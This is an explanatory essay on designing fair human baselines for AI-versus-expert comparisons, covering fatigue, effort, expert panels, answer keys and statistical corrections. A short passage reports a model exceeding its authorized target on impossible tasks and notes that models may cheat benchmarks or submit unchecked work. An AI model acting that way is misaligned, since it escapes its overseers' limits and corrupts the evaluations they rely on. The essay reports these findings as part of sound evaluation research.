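AI systems improved quickly on these problems in the following months. Kwa and colleagues counted an AI attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 succeeded in 11% of its attempts, and o3 succeeded in 40% by the spring of 2025. Unless the human scores were very skewed, about half of the people would have reached the group's average, so o3 was already close to a typical expert.

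If the human experts on RE-Bench got tired, their scores would fall and the AI would look better because it had a lower score to match. The task's official length would still be eight hours. However, the experts could use AI tools, which probably raised their scores. A comparison with unaided people would need a lower target, which the AI would reach more often.

METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

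Random assignment makes this comparison less vulnerable to fatigue than most, since both groups had the same task and the same hours. But the Opus 4.6 group took all of its working time to reach the result that the other group reached halfway through. If people slow down in their last few hours, tiredness delayed the Opus 4.6 group more, and part of the 1.8-fold speed-up comes from needing fewer tired hours. This is a confound if the claim is about the models alone, but it is a real benefit for an employer who wants to know how soon the work will be done.

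### When models give up

Models sometimes abandon tasks, though not out of boredom. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 had stopped too early in 16 of the 32 failed attempts they examined, either submitting nonsense or handing in a solution without checking it. GPT-4, an older model, had done this in 8 of 31 failures. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of o1's. The higher share of abandoned tasks doesn't necessarily mean o1 was less persistent, because it had solved many of the easier tasks and its failures were on harder ones.

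METR excluded attempts that people abandoned when it calculated task length, but counted attempts that models abandoned as failures, which lowered the models' time horizons. This makes sense if models quit because they can't do the task and people quit because another task pays better. But some of the people probably couldn't do the task either, and some of the models might have continued if prompted differently.

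Kwa and colleagues found that every model did better with a larger budget of text to work with, but most stopped improving long before they reached the limit, so more computing time would not have helped the older models much. METR still checks whether each new model had a large enough budget, since too low a limit would cut its work short, like sending people home after an hour.

Models can also get worse during a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed for a long series of simple steps, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy on each step still fell as the series went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier work contained some, rather like the novice chess players who played worse after an error. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned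 before answering.

This decline looks like fatigue on a graph of accuracy over time, but a break does nothing for a model. Deleting the earlier mistakes from its working text should help. Researchers who want to know how well a model can perform could therefore restart it with a clean summary of its progress, just as they could let people rest. If they want to know how a product works in daily use, they should leave its errors in place unless the product removes them itself.

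People and AI systems also differ in how many attempts they get. METR runs each AI system six times on every task and uses its average success rate, so one success in six doesn't count as solving the task. A model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts 98% of the time.

Real models are much less random than this. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore help, but even with six attempts and someone to pick out the successes, it could solve about two thirds of these tasks at most. To compare a model with people who had three attempts at each puzzle, as in H-ARC, researchers should give the model three attempts as well.

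The time a model spends on a task is also becoming a poor guide to how well it does. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI calculated these times in simulations. A person who finished in half the time might have rushed, but Astra was also more accurate.

A model can also be too persistent. OpenAI tested its models on very difficult or impossible tasks and found that, without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a benchmark, a model that keeps trying may get a high score without doing the task. METR's reviewers therefore look for cheating in AI attempts before calculating a horizon, much as they used screen recordings to check whether people had used forbidden AI tools.

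## What expert panels correct and what they leave

Researchers can test an *expert panel*, several experts whose judgements are combined into one answer. A panel usually scores higher than its average member, so a model can beat the typical expert and still lose to a panel of five. Combining answers removes some of the errors caused by tiredness and low effort, because one expert may notice what a tired colleague overlooks, but it doesn't remove errors that all the experts make.

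### Ways of combining experts

In a *majority vote*, each expert answers every question alone, and the panel's answer is the one most of them chose. A *quorum rule* changes the number of votes required. For example, a screening programme might recall a woman if two out of five radiologists were concerned. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) applied both kinds of rule to mammograms and found that groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists.

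*Averaging* suits numerical answers, such as estimates of how long a task will take. English breast screening uses *independent double reading*, in which two experts judge each case separately and a third may settle their disagreements.

Experts can also discuss a case until they reach a *consensus*. This lets someone who has noticed a faint mark point it out to the others, but a senior or forceful member may talk the group into a wrong answer. Organisers of a *Delphi* study try to prevent this by keeping answers anonymous. They send everyone a questionnaire, then a summary of the group's answers, and let people revise their answers in one or more further rounds. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review, found that Delphi groups did better than a purely statistical combination of answers in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in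 five studies and worse in one, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

| Method | What each expert does | Can members work at different times? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, quorum or averaging | Answers every question once | Yes |
| Double reading | Answers every question once; a third person may see disputed cases | Yes |
| Discussion to consensus | Answers alone, then discusses disputed cases | Not during a live discussion |
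| Delphi | Answers, reads the feedback and answers again | Yes, within each round |

### Time and dropout

A vote among five people takes five times as many hours as testing one person, but nobody works longer than they would alone. A Delphi study takes more of each person's time. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* describes a medical study whose panellists were told to expect 30 to 45 minutes per round, or up to two and a quarter hours over three rounds.

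Some panel members drop out between rounds of voting. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, looked at 31 Delphi studies about which outcomes medical trials should measure. Between 45% and 100% of the people invited to the second round completed it, and in most studies at least 80% did. The response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items and 0.8 points lower for every ten extra panel members. At that rate, a 100-item questionnaire would have a response rate about 11 points lower than a 20-item one. Answering a hard exam question takes longer than rating an outcome, so it might drive away more people.

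*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to such studies, lists holidays, job changes, loss of interest and memories of how long the previous round took among the likely reasons panellists drop out. In *Beyond the canvas*, a study of how to recognise artistic talent, 107 of 120 panellists finished all three rounds. Of the nine who left after the first, five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest, although some may have lost interest and given another reason out of politeness.

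Gargon and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be the ones who leave, which would make the panel look more united than it is. If six of ten experts agree and two of the four dissenters quit, agreement rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

### Occasion noise

An expert's answer can also depend on the day. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, discuss professionals who decide the same case differently in the morning and the afternoon, or on Monday and Wednesday. They call this variation within one person *occasion noise*. A summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, gives the example of a judge who is tired, in a bad mood or in a hurry on some days and rested and attentive on others. It distinguishes this from *level noise*, such as the difference between a judge who is always tough and one who is always lenient. The Conversation's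 *Daniel Kahneman on noise* mentions fingerprint analysts who reach different conclusions about the same print at different times.

Averaging reduces occasion noise if the noise affects each person separately. Suppose five experts estimate how many hours a task takes, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 hours. But if half of the variance comes from something that affects all five alike, such as a long day of estimating together, averaging doesn't reduce that half. The standard deviation is then √(50 + 50/5) ≈ 7.7 hours, so most of the benefit of having five people is lost.

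To measure occasion noise, researchers have to give the same people the same items twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers. If researchers test everyone only once, they can't tell an expert who never knows the answer from one who knows it on most days.

### Five judges who tire together

The same problem affects votes. Suppose five judges answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

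10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90.

This is an instance of a *jury theorem*, which describes when a group decides better than one person (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021, *Jury Theorems*). Condorcet's classic version requires each judge to be right more often than not and to make errors independently of the others.

Now suppose that all five judges are tired on the same fifth of the questions and can only guess. Each judge's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. On those questions, a majority of five guesses is no better than one guess, so the panel's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 82%. If each judge were instead tired on a different, random fifth, each would still average 70%, but a tired judge would usually have alert colleagues.

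| | One judge | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 75% | 90% |
| Each tired on a different random fifth | 70% | 84% |
| All tired on the same fifth | 70% | 82% |

When the judges tire together, the panel loses about eight points and the individual only five. A researcher who measured the fatigue loss *f* in individuals and applied it to a panel's score would therefore correct too little. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because even a very large panel that tires together has to guess on a fifth of the questions and so can't score above 90%. An equally large panel whose members tire separately would approach 100%.

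Panel members should see the questions in different orders, because if they all work from question 1 to question 100 in an evening, they will probably all be most tired on the last twenty. They should also work on separate schedules, since shuffling the questions won't help if all five have just finished a night shift. The gain may be small when sessions are short. The English screening trial that reversed the order for one of two readers found no detectable difference in the number of cancers caught.

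When tired, the watchers and radiologists described earlier mostly became more reluctant to report a signal. A panel can compensate for that by requiring fewer votes, though no voting rule could compensate if its members were guessing. Suppose five independent watchers each have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. A majority vote would catch 97% of signals, with false alarms on 3% of non-signals. If their thresholds become stricter and their individual rates fall to 69% and 7%, the majority catches only 82%. Requiring two votes instead of three brings the hit rate back to 97%, with 4% false alarms.

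Experts who meet to discuss cases are especially likely to tire together. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* reports that hospital teams planning cancer treatment can meet for up to five hours and often spend less than two minutes on a patient. In *Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue*, Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues (2019) observed a 15-member breast cancer team in London whose meetings lasted about three hours. They rated the information the team had about each patient on a scale from 6 to 30. In ten meetings without a break, the average rating fell from 16.4 in the first half to 15.1 in the second. In ten later meetings with a ten-minute break for tea and snacks, it stayed at about 16.

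The break probably helped, but this was one team with no control group, and its workload was growing over the same period. The ratings also measure how well people shared information, and we don't know how many treatment decisions were worse as a result.

### Errors that rested experts share

Experts can make the same mistakes even when nobody is tired. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had medical novices diagnose lung cancer from 30 CT scans. Those who worked without AI help were right 67.8% of the time. When the researchers combined their answers into simulated committees of three, the majority was right 70.5% of the time. That figure would have been 75.6% if their errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two thirds of the expected gain.

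That is a loss of five points. In the five-judge example, the difference between judges tiring together and tiring separately was two points. Some scans mislead most people, and on those a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single novice. These novices had also just received the same training, so experts from different hospitals might share fewer errors.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels violate the assumption that members judge independently, because all the members rely on the same evidence. If a scan is too blurred to show a tumour, twenty radiologists will do little better than one. Letting them rest won't help either, but taking a second scan might.

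### Pooled diagnoses

Combining experts' judgments can backfire if some experts are much better than others. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They combined the diagnoses in two ways, by taking the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's answer. A group outperformed its best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

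Fatigue can create these differences. Three independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time would reach 90% by majority vote. If two of them tire and fall to 65%, the panel reaches only 79%, slightly less than the 80% the rested doctor would reach alone.

Confidence may not be a good way to find that doctor. In *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, Blanchard et al. (2024) simulated groups of three to nine general practitioners. Counting everyone's diagnosis equally improved accuracy substantially, and more so in larger groups, but choosing diagnoses by confidence improved it only marginally.

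The largest studies of pooled diagnosis use the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students diagnose written cases. Open-ended diagnoses are harder to pool than yes-or-no answers. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes software that matches different names for the same disease, then scores each doctor's list, giving one point to the first diagnosis, half a point to the second, and so on. Across 1,333 cases, accuracy was 46% for single diagnosticians and 76% for groups of ten, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* that groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists'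 own field.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to the same kind of pool. They used 2,133 cases and 40,762 physician diagnoses.

| | Cases where the correct diagnosis was not on the list |
|---|---|
| One physician | 49% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% |
| One language model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |

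The best of these models performed much better than a single physician but much worse than five. Both comparisons are correct, but a headline saying that AI beats doctors would rest on only the first.

The comparison with single physicians is also uneven. The researchers asked the models for five diagnoses per case, whereas physicians could enter as few as one, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. Physicians who were using an app to practise may not have bothered to write down their fourth and fifth ideas. Weak effort, *e*, would explain that loss, and pooling repairs part of it, since five people with one idea each can produce a list of five. The physicians worked separately and at different times, so they are unlikely to have tired on the same cases.

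Groups that included both people and models did best. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, a single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. The models came out in 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are much stronger, so the benefit of adding a physician may have changed.

### How an agreed answer key changes the score

Some tests have no independent source of correct answers, so researchers ask experts to supply them. Experts settle an *adjudicated* answer key by reviewing their disagreements instead of just counting votes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two methods on retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Three retina specialists graded damage on a five-step scale from none to most severe, then discussed every image they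 had disagreed on.

Of the 210 images graded moderate or worse after discussion, individual specialists had originally missed 18% to 26%, and their majority vote had missed 25, or 11.9%. Voting therefore corrected many individual mistakes, and discussion corrected more of them. A separate group of three ophthalmologists also graded the images. Their majority differed from the adjudicated key most often because they had overlooked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Other mistakes, such as taking dust on the lens for disease, recurred across many images.

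The new key changed the scores of models that had not changed themselves:

| Area under the curve (AUC) | Majority-vote key | Adjudicated key |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model was only 0.008 better than the earlier model with sharper images when scored with the majority-vote key, but 0.026 better when scored with the adjudicated key. Errors in the majority-vote key had hidden two thirds of the improvement.

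Adjudication still misses errors that all the specialists share. They discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so if all three had overlooked the same bulge, the mistake went into the answer key. Such mistakes could be more common when three people grade their last hundred images late at night, and a model that gave the correct answer would then be marked wrong. The specialists also said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than is usual in everyday practice. That precision is desirable in an answer key, but a human baseline made the same way would reflect a standard of care that few patients receive.

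### Matching the panel to the model

Whether it is fair to compare a panel with one run of a model depends on which human performance the model is claimed to match. If a hospital has two radiologists read every scan, the model has to match the pair's joint performance, but a five-doctor panel is too high a standard where patients normally see one doctor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain their choice whenever the human result is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, which would at least make the mismatch visible.

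Giving the model five runs and a majority vote still leaves the panel with an advantage, because runs of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a model is always right on 60 of 100 questions, always wrong on 20, and right 75% of the time on the other 20. It averages 75%, like the five judges, but a majority vote over five runs raises its score only to 78%, while the five independent judges reached 90%.

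The mismatch can also favour the machine. Krause and colleagues trained ten models, combined their predictions, and compared the result with individual doctors. This comparison is reasonable if a clinic would buy the combined system, since running ten small models is cheaper than hiring ten doctors. It is weaker evidence that the software reads an image better than a doctor, because combining the doctors' answers might have improved their results too.

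Using the same experts both to set the answer key and to serve as the baseline is harder to defend. Three independent experts might each be right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their majority vote sets the key, each expert will agree with it 81% of the time, because their own vote helped decide it. An equally accurate outsider will agree with it only 67% of the time. A perfect model would score 84%, because the key is wrong on 16% of the questions. Its measured lead over the experts would be three points, instead of the true 25.

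The three retina specialists were in a similar position, because Krause and colleagues scored the specialists' first grades against the key the specialists later agreed on. One specialist caught 82% of the moderate or worse cases and the other two about 75%. The one who scored highest may have been the best at reading images, or the most persuasive in the discussion. The three ophthalmologists had no part in setting the key and caught 75% to 76%, so helping to set it probably gave the other two specialists little advantage.

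Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the correct answers from a source other than the people being tested. On the Human Diagnosis Project, the person who writes each case supplies the diagnosis, and an editorial board checks it before anyone else attempts the case. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed a study in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel, and the correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue. Any mistakes the endoscopists made through fatigue could lower their scores but couldn't change the answer key.

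## A fairer design for human baselines, with a worked example

An independent answer key stops tired experts from changing what counts as correct, but tiredness can still lower their scores. Researchers can measure this effect only if they plan for it before testing anyone. Suppose the people in the opening example, who scored 78% against the model's 82%, were 30 professional chemists who answered 120 questions in six hours for a flat fee. Nobody could tell from that score alone how many points rest or a bonus would have added. A better study could keep the same questions but organise the testing differently.

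### Stating the claim and testing two conditions

The researchers should first write down which human performance the claim is about, because that determines whom they test and in what state. Here the claim could be about chemists at their best or chemists on an ordinary working day. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly advises evaluators to state the intent of an evaluation and the contexts it should inform.

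The claim could also cover either these 120 questions alone or all questions like them. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Generalized accuracy is harder to establish because the model might have done less well on another 120 questions.

Next, the researchers should randomly assign chemists to two conditions. In the rested condition, people work for at most two hours a day, after a normal night's sleep, and can earn a bonus. In the ordinary condition, they work as long as they do in their jobs, for similar rewards. If the two groups score about the same, the choice of baseline matters little. If the rested group scores 80% and the ordinary group 70%, a model that scores 75% does better than chemists under ordinary conditions but worse than rested chemists who can earn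 a bonus. To learn whether rest or pay made the difference, the researchers would need to vary the two separately, which takes four groups.

### Question order, session length and breaks

Each chemist should see the questions in a different random order. Otherwise a hard final section would look like fatigue. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes an analysis of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. When questions appeared late in the test, the share of correct answers fell by as much as 17 percentage points on some and rose by up to 3 on others. Random order spreads the loss evenly across the questions so that researchers can measure it, but it doesn't remove the average loss.

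They should also randomise session length. Half the chemists could answer all 120 questions in one day, and the other half could answer 40 a day for three days. Both groups would reach the last 40 questions with the same amount of practice, but only the first group would already have worked for four hours that day.

The result is hard to guess in advance. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students took versions of the SAT, an American college admissions test, lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. They felt more tired in the longer sessions, but their average scores were higher than in the shortest one.

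Participants should be free to take breaks when they like, unless the job the claim is about forbids it. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* reports that breaks of five to ten minutes with food, light exercise or mindfulness improved speed and accuracy in several kinds of work, so a study without breaks could create fatigue that the real job doesn't. But permitting breaks may not reproduce the workplace either. *Give me a break!* points out that laboratory participants take breaks as instructed, whereas employees may keep working to avoid looking lazy.

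The researchers should record how long each person slept and when they started, paused and gave each answer. *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance* found that medical students did worse on later questions, but it did not measure their fatigue directly, so loss of interest could also explain the result. The researchers should also randomize start times, since people who volunteer for evening sessions may differ from those who prefer mornings.

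Something close to this happened in Danish schools. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) analysed about two million tests whose timing depended on class schedules and the availability of computer rooms. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. The hourly loss was 1.3% among the weakest pupils and 0.4% among the strongest, so experts may lose even less. Gino has faced questions about the data in other papers, but Sievertsen states on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled their data, that she never had access to the raw data for this one.

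### Pay, time, tools and attempts

The researchers could pay every chemist for the full six hours, even those who finish early, and add a bonus for each correct answer. Nobody would then earn more by rushing. The bonus should be the same for every question, so that later ones remain worth the effort.

An example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, follows part of this advice. Its hypothetical experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% or $200 for above 80%. The hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry. But an expert who is sure of scoring 75% and can't get above 80% earns nothing more for another correct answer, and the top bonus is only an eighth of the $1,600 they could earn for their time.

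People and models should also take the same version of the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three AI companies' reports with the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them from other sources. On a virology test, however, the people whose scores were available had to find every correct option, while the model only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on a version that asked for one option and 44% on one that asked for all of them, so a model could appear to beat virologists just because it had the easier test.

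Equal time is harder to define, since a model may answer in seconds. For a claim about accuracy, each side should have enough time that more would hardly help. Researchers should check this with a few people and a few model runs. Both sides should have the same reference works and calculators, unless the claim is about a workplace where people and models have different ones.

The number of attempts can determine whether the model or the experts score higher. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 52.6% over five runs, but scores 63.7% when it has more computing resources and keeps the best of five answers. Experts who averaged 62% would outscore the model only in the first case.

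### Detecting weak effort

Very fast answers are the easiest sign of weak effort to measure. If nobody could read a question in under ten seconds, an answer after four seconds is probably a guess. The researchers should set these time limits from a pilot study, without looking at whether the fast answers were right. According to *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, rapid guessing increases as a test goes on and is more common in the afternoon. A rapid guess can therefore be a sign of fatigue as well as indifference.

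Researchers can also repeat a few questions several hours apart, or use pairs that test the same fact in different words. Someone who answers correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon probably knew the answer, though they could also have guessed correctly the first time.

A third check is to scatter some very easy questions through the test. A chemist who gets the symbol for sodium wrong has almost certainly had a lapse of attention. Suppose every question has four options, and the error rate on easy questions rises from 1% in the first hour to 6% in the last. A random answer is wrong three quarters of the time, so people are probably answering an extra 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7% of questions at random. On questions they would otherwise get right 80% of the time, this extra guessing would lower their score by about 0.067 × (80 − 25) ≈ 3.7 points.

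Removing the people who fail these checks after seeing their scores creates a new bias. Suppose all 30 chemists tried equally hard and their scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. If the researchers found something suspicious about each of the five lowest scorers and dropped them, the average would rise by about 2.4 points. Low scorers are easy to suspect because everyone gives a few odd answers, and nobody looks for them among people who did well.

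Excluding people who fail the checks can distort the comparison between pay groups, even if the rule was fixed in advance. If a bonus persuades careless people to concentrate, fewer of them will fail. The exclusions would then fall mostly on careless people who weren't offered the bonus, hiding part of its effect. The main analysis should therefore include everyone, in the group they were assigned to. The researchers can report a second analysis without the people who failed, using rules they published beforehand. If the claim is about ordinary work, careless people belong in the baseline anyway, provided the real workforce is about as careless.

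### Checking for undisclosed AI use

Participants who secretly use AI can cause the opposite problem by making the baseline too high. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run experiments on how much AI helps people. One difficulty they identified was that people in the group without AI can easily get access to it.

The most reliable way to prevent copying is to test people in a supervised room, on computers without internet access. If most chemists have to work from home, the researchers could randomly select some for supervised sessions. Being watched usually makes people work harder, so if the supervised group scores clearly lower, copying at home becomes a likely explanation.

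Wrong answers can also help identify participants who may have used an AI model. On a question with four options, two people who choose a wrong answer at random will pick the same one a third of the time. A participant who shares 80% of a popular model's wrong answers is therefore worth investigating. But people and models can choose the same tempting wrong option, so the right comparison is with how often supervised participants share the model's wrong answers. This check fails when the model makes few mistakes.

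Screen recordings, pasted text and long answers that arrive at regular intervals can add to the evidence. The researchers should decide beforehand how much evidence they need before excluding someone. If they investigate only high scorers, they will remove some honest experts and lower the baseline. They can also ask people afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that a truthful answer won't affect their pay.

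### A statistical model of the answers

Thirty chemists answering 120 questions give 3,600 answers, but the answers are not independent, because chemists vary in skill and questions vary in difficulty. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points for the human average, when the differences between chemists imply about 1.5.

A *mixed logistic regression* takes this into account. Let *p* be the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. The model is

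log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*₀ + *k*₁ × bonus + *k*₂ × position + *u* + *v*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. "Bonus" is 1 for people who could earn one and 0 for everyone else. "Position" runs from 0 for the first question to 1 for the last. So *k*₁ estimates the effect of pay, and *k*₂ estimates the change over the session. *u* is how far this person's ability lies above or below the average, and *v* is how much easier or harder than average this question is. The analysis treats both as random draws from bell curves and estimates the curves' widths.

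When accuracy is near 78%, a change of 0.1 on the left side corresponds to about 1.7 percentage points. A bonus that raised scores by two points would therefore give a *k*₁ of about 0.12, and a fall of 4.8 points over the session would give a *k*₂ of about −0.28.

*Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Rose, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) applied models of this kind to a one-hour test taken by about 1,600 German vocational students. Moving a science question from first to last place lowered the log odds of a correct answer by 0.487, which for an average student and question is a fall from about 68% correct to about 56%. The fall in reading was about half as large on the log-odds scale. In mathematics, students did best on questions in the middle of the test.

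A more detailed analysis showed that subject order explained the results better than position alone. Students did better on reading after a block of science than when reading came first, but worse after a block of mathematics. If the chemists' questions come in blocks by topic, the researchers should therefore randomise the order of the blocks and include that order in the model.

Two more terms would be useful. One would let the decline differ between people, which would measure their stamina. Rose and colleagues found no evidence of such differences, however, and 30 people may be too few to detect them. The other would let the decline differ between pay groups, since a bonus might help people keep up their effort in the last few hours.

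### Separating practice from fatigue

The position term can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of practice. By question 61, everyone has had 60 questions in which to improve and to tire. If scores fall by 0.8 points an hour, fatigue may be lowering them by 0.8 with no gain from practice, or lowering them by 1.8 while practice raises them by 1. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the 0.8 estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

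Rising scores are just as ambiguous. In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students who took one long exam scored 74% on the first 50 questions and 79% on the second 50. They may not have tired, or warming up or easier later questions may have offset their fatigue.

Randomly timed breaks help because they reduce fatigue without adding practice. Suppose half of the chemists must take a 30-minute break after two hours and the other half after four. In the third hour, everyone has answered at least 40 questions, but only the first group has just rested. If that group scores 79% and the other 77%, the break added about two points. In the fifth hour, the second group has just rested, while the first has worked for two hours since its break. The researchers can replace position in the regression with the number of questions answered so far and the time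 since the last long break.

The breaks people choose for themselves can't show whether breaks help, because people tend to pause when they are tired. Those who have just paused may do worse than those who felt no need to, so a helpful break could look harmful. The chemists can still pause when they like, as long as the compulsory break comes at a random time.

A break may restore people only partly. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that 15 minutes of rest made people faster just afterwards but not by the end of the session. It also cites evidence that performance declines more steeply after long breaks than after short ones. If recovery is only partial, the two points in the example would understate the total loss from fatigue. Sessions on separate days allow a fuller recovery, although sleep may also strengthen what people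 learned the day before.

Another approach is to track the mental operations each question requires. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* does this for operations that a test uses repeatedly. In real data, it found improvement on some operations and fatigue on others within the same test. This approach works for puzzles built from a few known rules, but it would be hard to apply to a varied set of chemistry questions.

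### The four-point lead

Suppose the researchers test 60 chemists for six hours each. Half receive a flat fee and average 78%. The other half can also earn a bonus and average 80%. Scores have a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups and fall by 0.8 points an hour. The claim is that the model, at 82%, beats chemists at their best, which the researchers define as fresh and well paid.

Over six hours, the average answer comes three hours after the start, so fatigue cost the chemists *f* = 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. The two pay groups give *e* = 80 − 78 = 2. The corrected gap is

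*G*\* = 4 − (2.4 + 2) = −0.4.

The model's four-point lead has become a tiny lead for the chemists. But with 30 people and a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the human average is 8/√30 ≈ 1.5 points before we consider the uncertainty in *f* and *e*, so this evidence doesn't show that either side leads.

The estimate of *e* is especially rough because it is a difference between two groups of 30. Its standard error is about 2.1 points, so chance could easily have produced the whole effect. The errors in *H* and *e* partly cancel, because adding *e* to the flat-fee average gives the bonus group's average, 80%, which has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the standard error of *f* is 0.9, the combined standard error is √(1.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.7, and the 95% confidence interval for *G*\* runs from about −3.8 to +3.0.

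The result also depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | *f* | *e* | *G*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| The bonus halves the hourly decline | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Scores decline only as fast as in the Danish tests | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| The claim is about an ordinary day much like the flat-fee session | 0 | 0 | +4.0 |

In the second row, the bonus group tires more slowly, so there is less fatigue to correct for. The third row shows that a decline of 0.8 points an hour is large, at 10% of a standard deviation. That is about eleven times the decline Sievertsen and colleagues found, although they measured the effect of time of day, not hours of continuous testing.

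The last row uses the same data but leads to a different conclusion. If six hours for a flat fee resembles the chemists' normal work, no correction is needed and the model's lead is four points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 7. The study would then support the claim that the model beats chemists on an ordinary day, but not that it beats them at their best.

These intervals treat the model's 82% as exact, which is reasonable for a claim about these 120 questions if the model's score hardly varies between runs. For a claim about chemistry questions in general, the model's score alone would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Some of that error would cancel in the comparison because the model and the people answered the same questions, but the ordinary-day lead could also become uncertain.

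### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM already calls for much of the information readers need to judge this study. At a minimum, a report must give the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated people, how long they actually spent on a typical question and how uncertain the human score is. It should mention any signs of poor motivation.

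The original flat-fee study could meet all of these requirements and still not show whether the model beats chemists at their best. This is partly by design, since STREAM grades how well developers report an evaluation, not how well they ran it, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on running baselines. Under STREAM, developers should disclose conditions that may have affected performance, which would include a decline over six hours, but researchers can disclose a decline only if they looked for one. Reports would be more useful if they also gave human scores by hour, the rules for order and breaks, and the results with and without exclusions.

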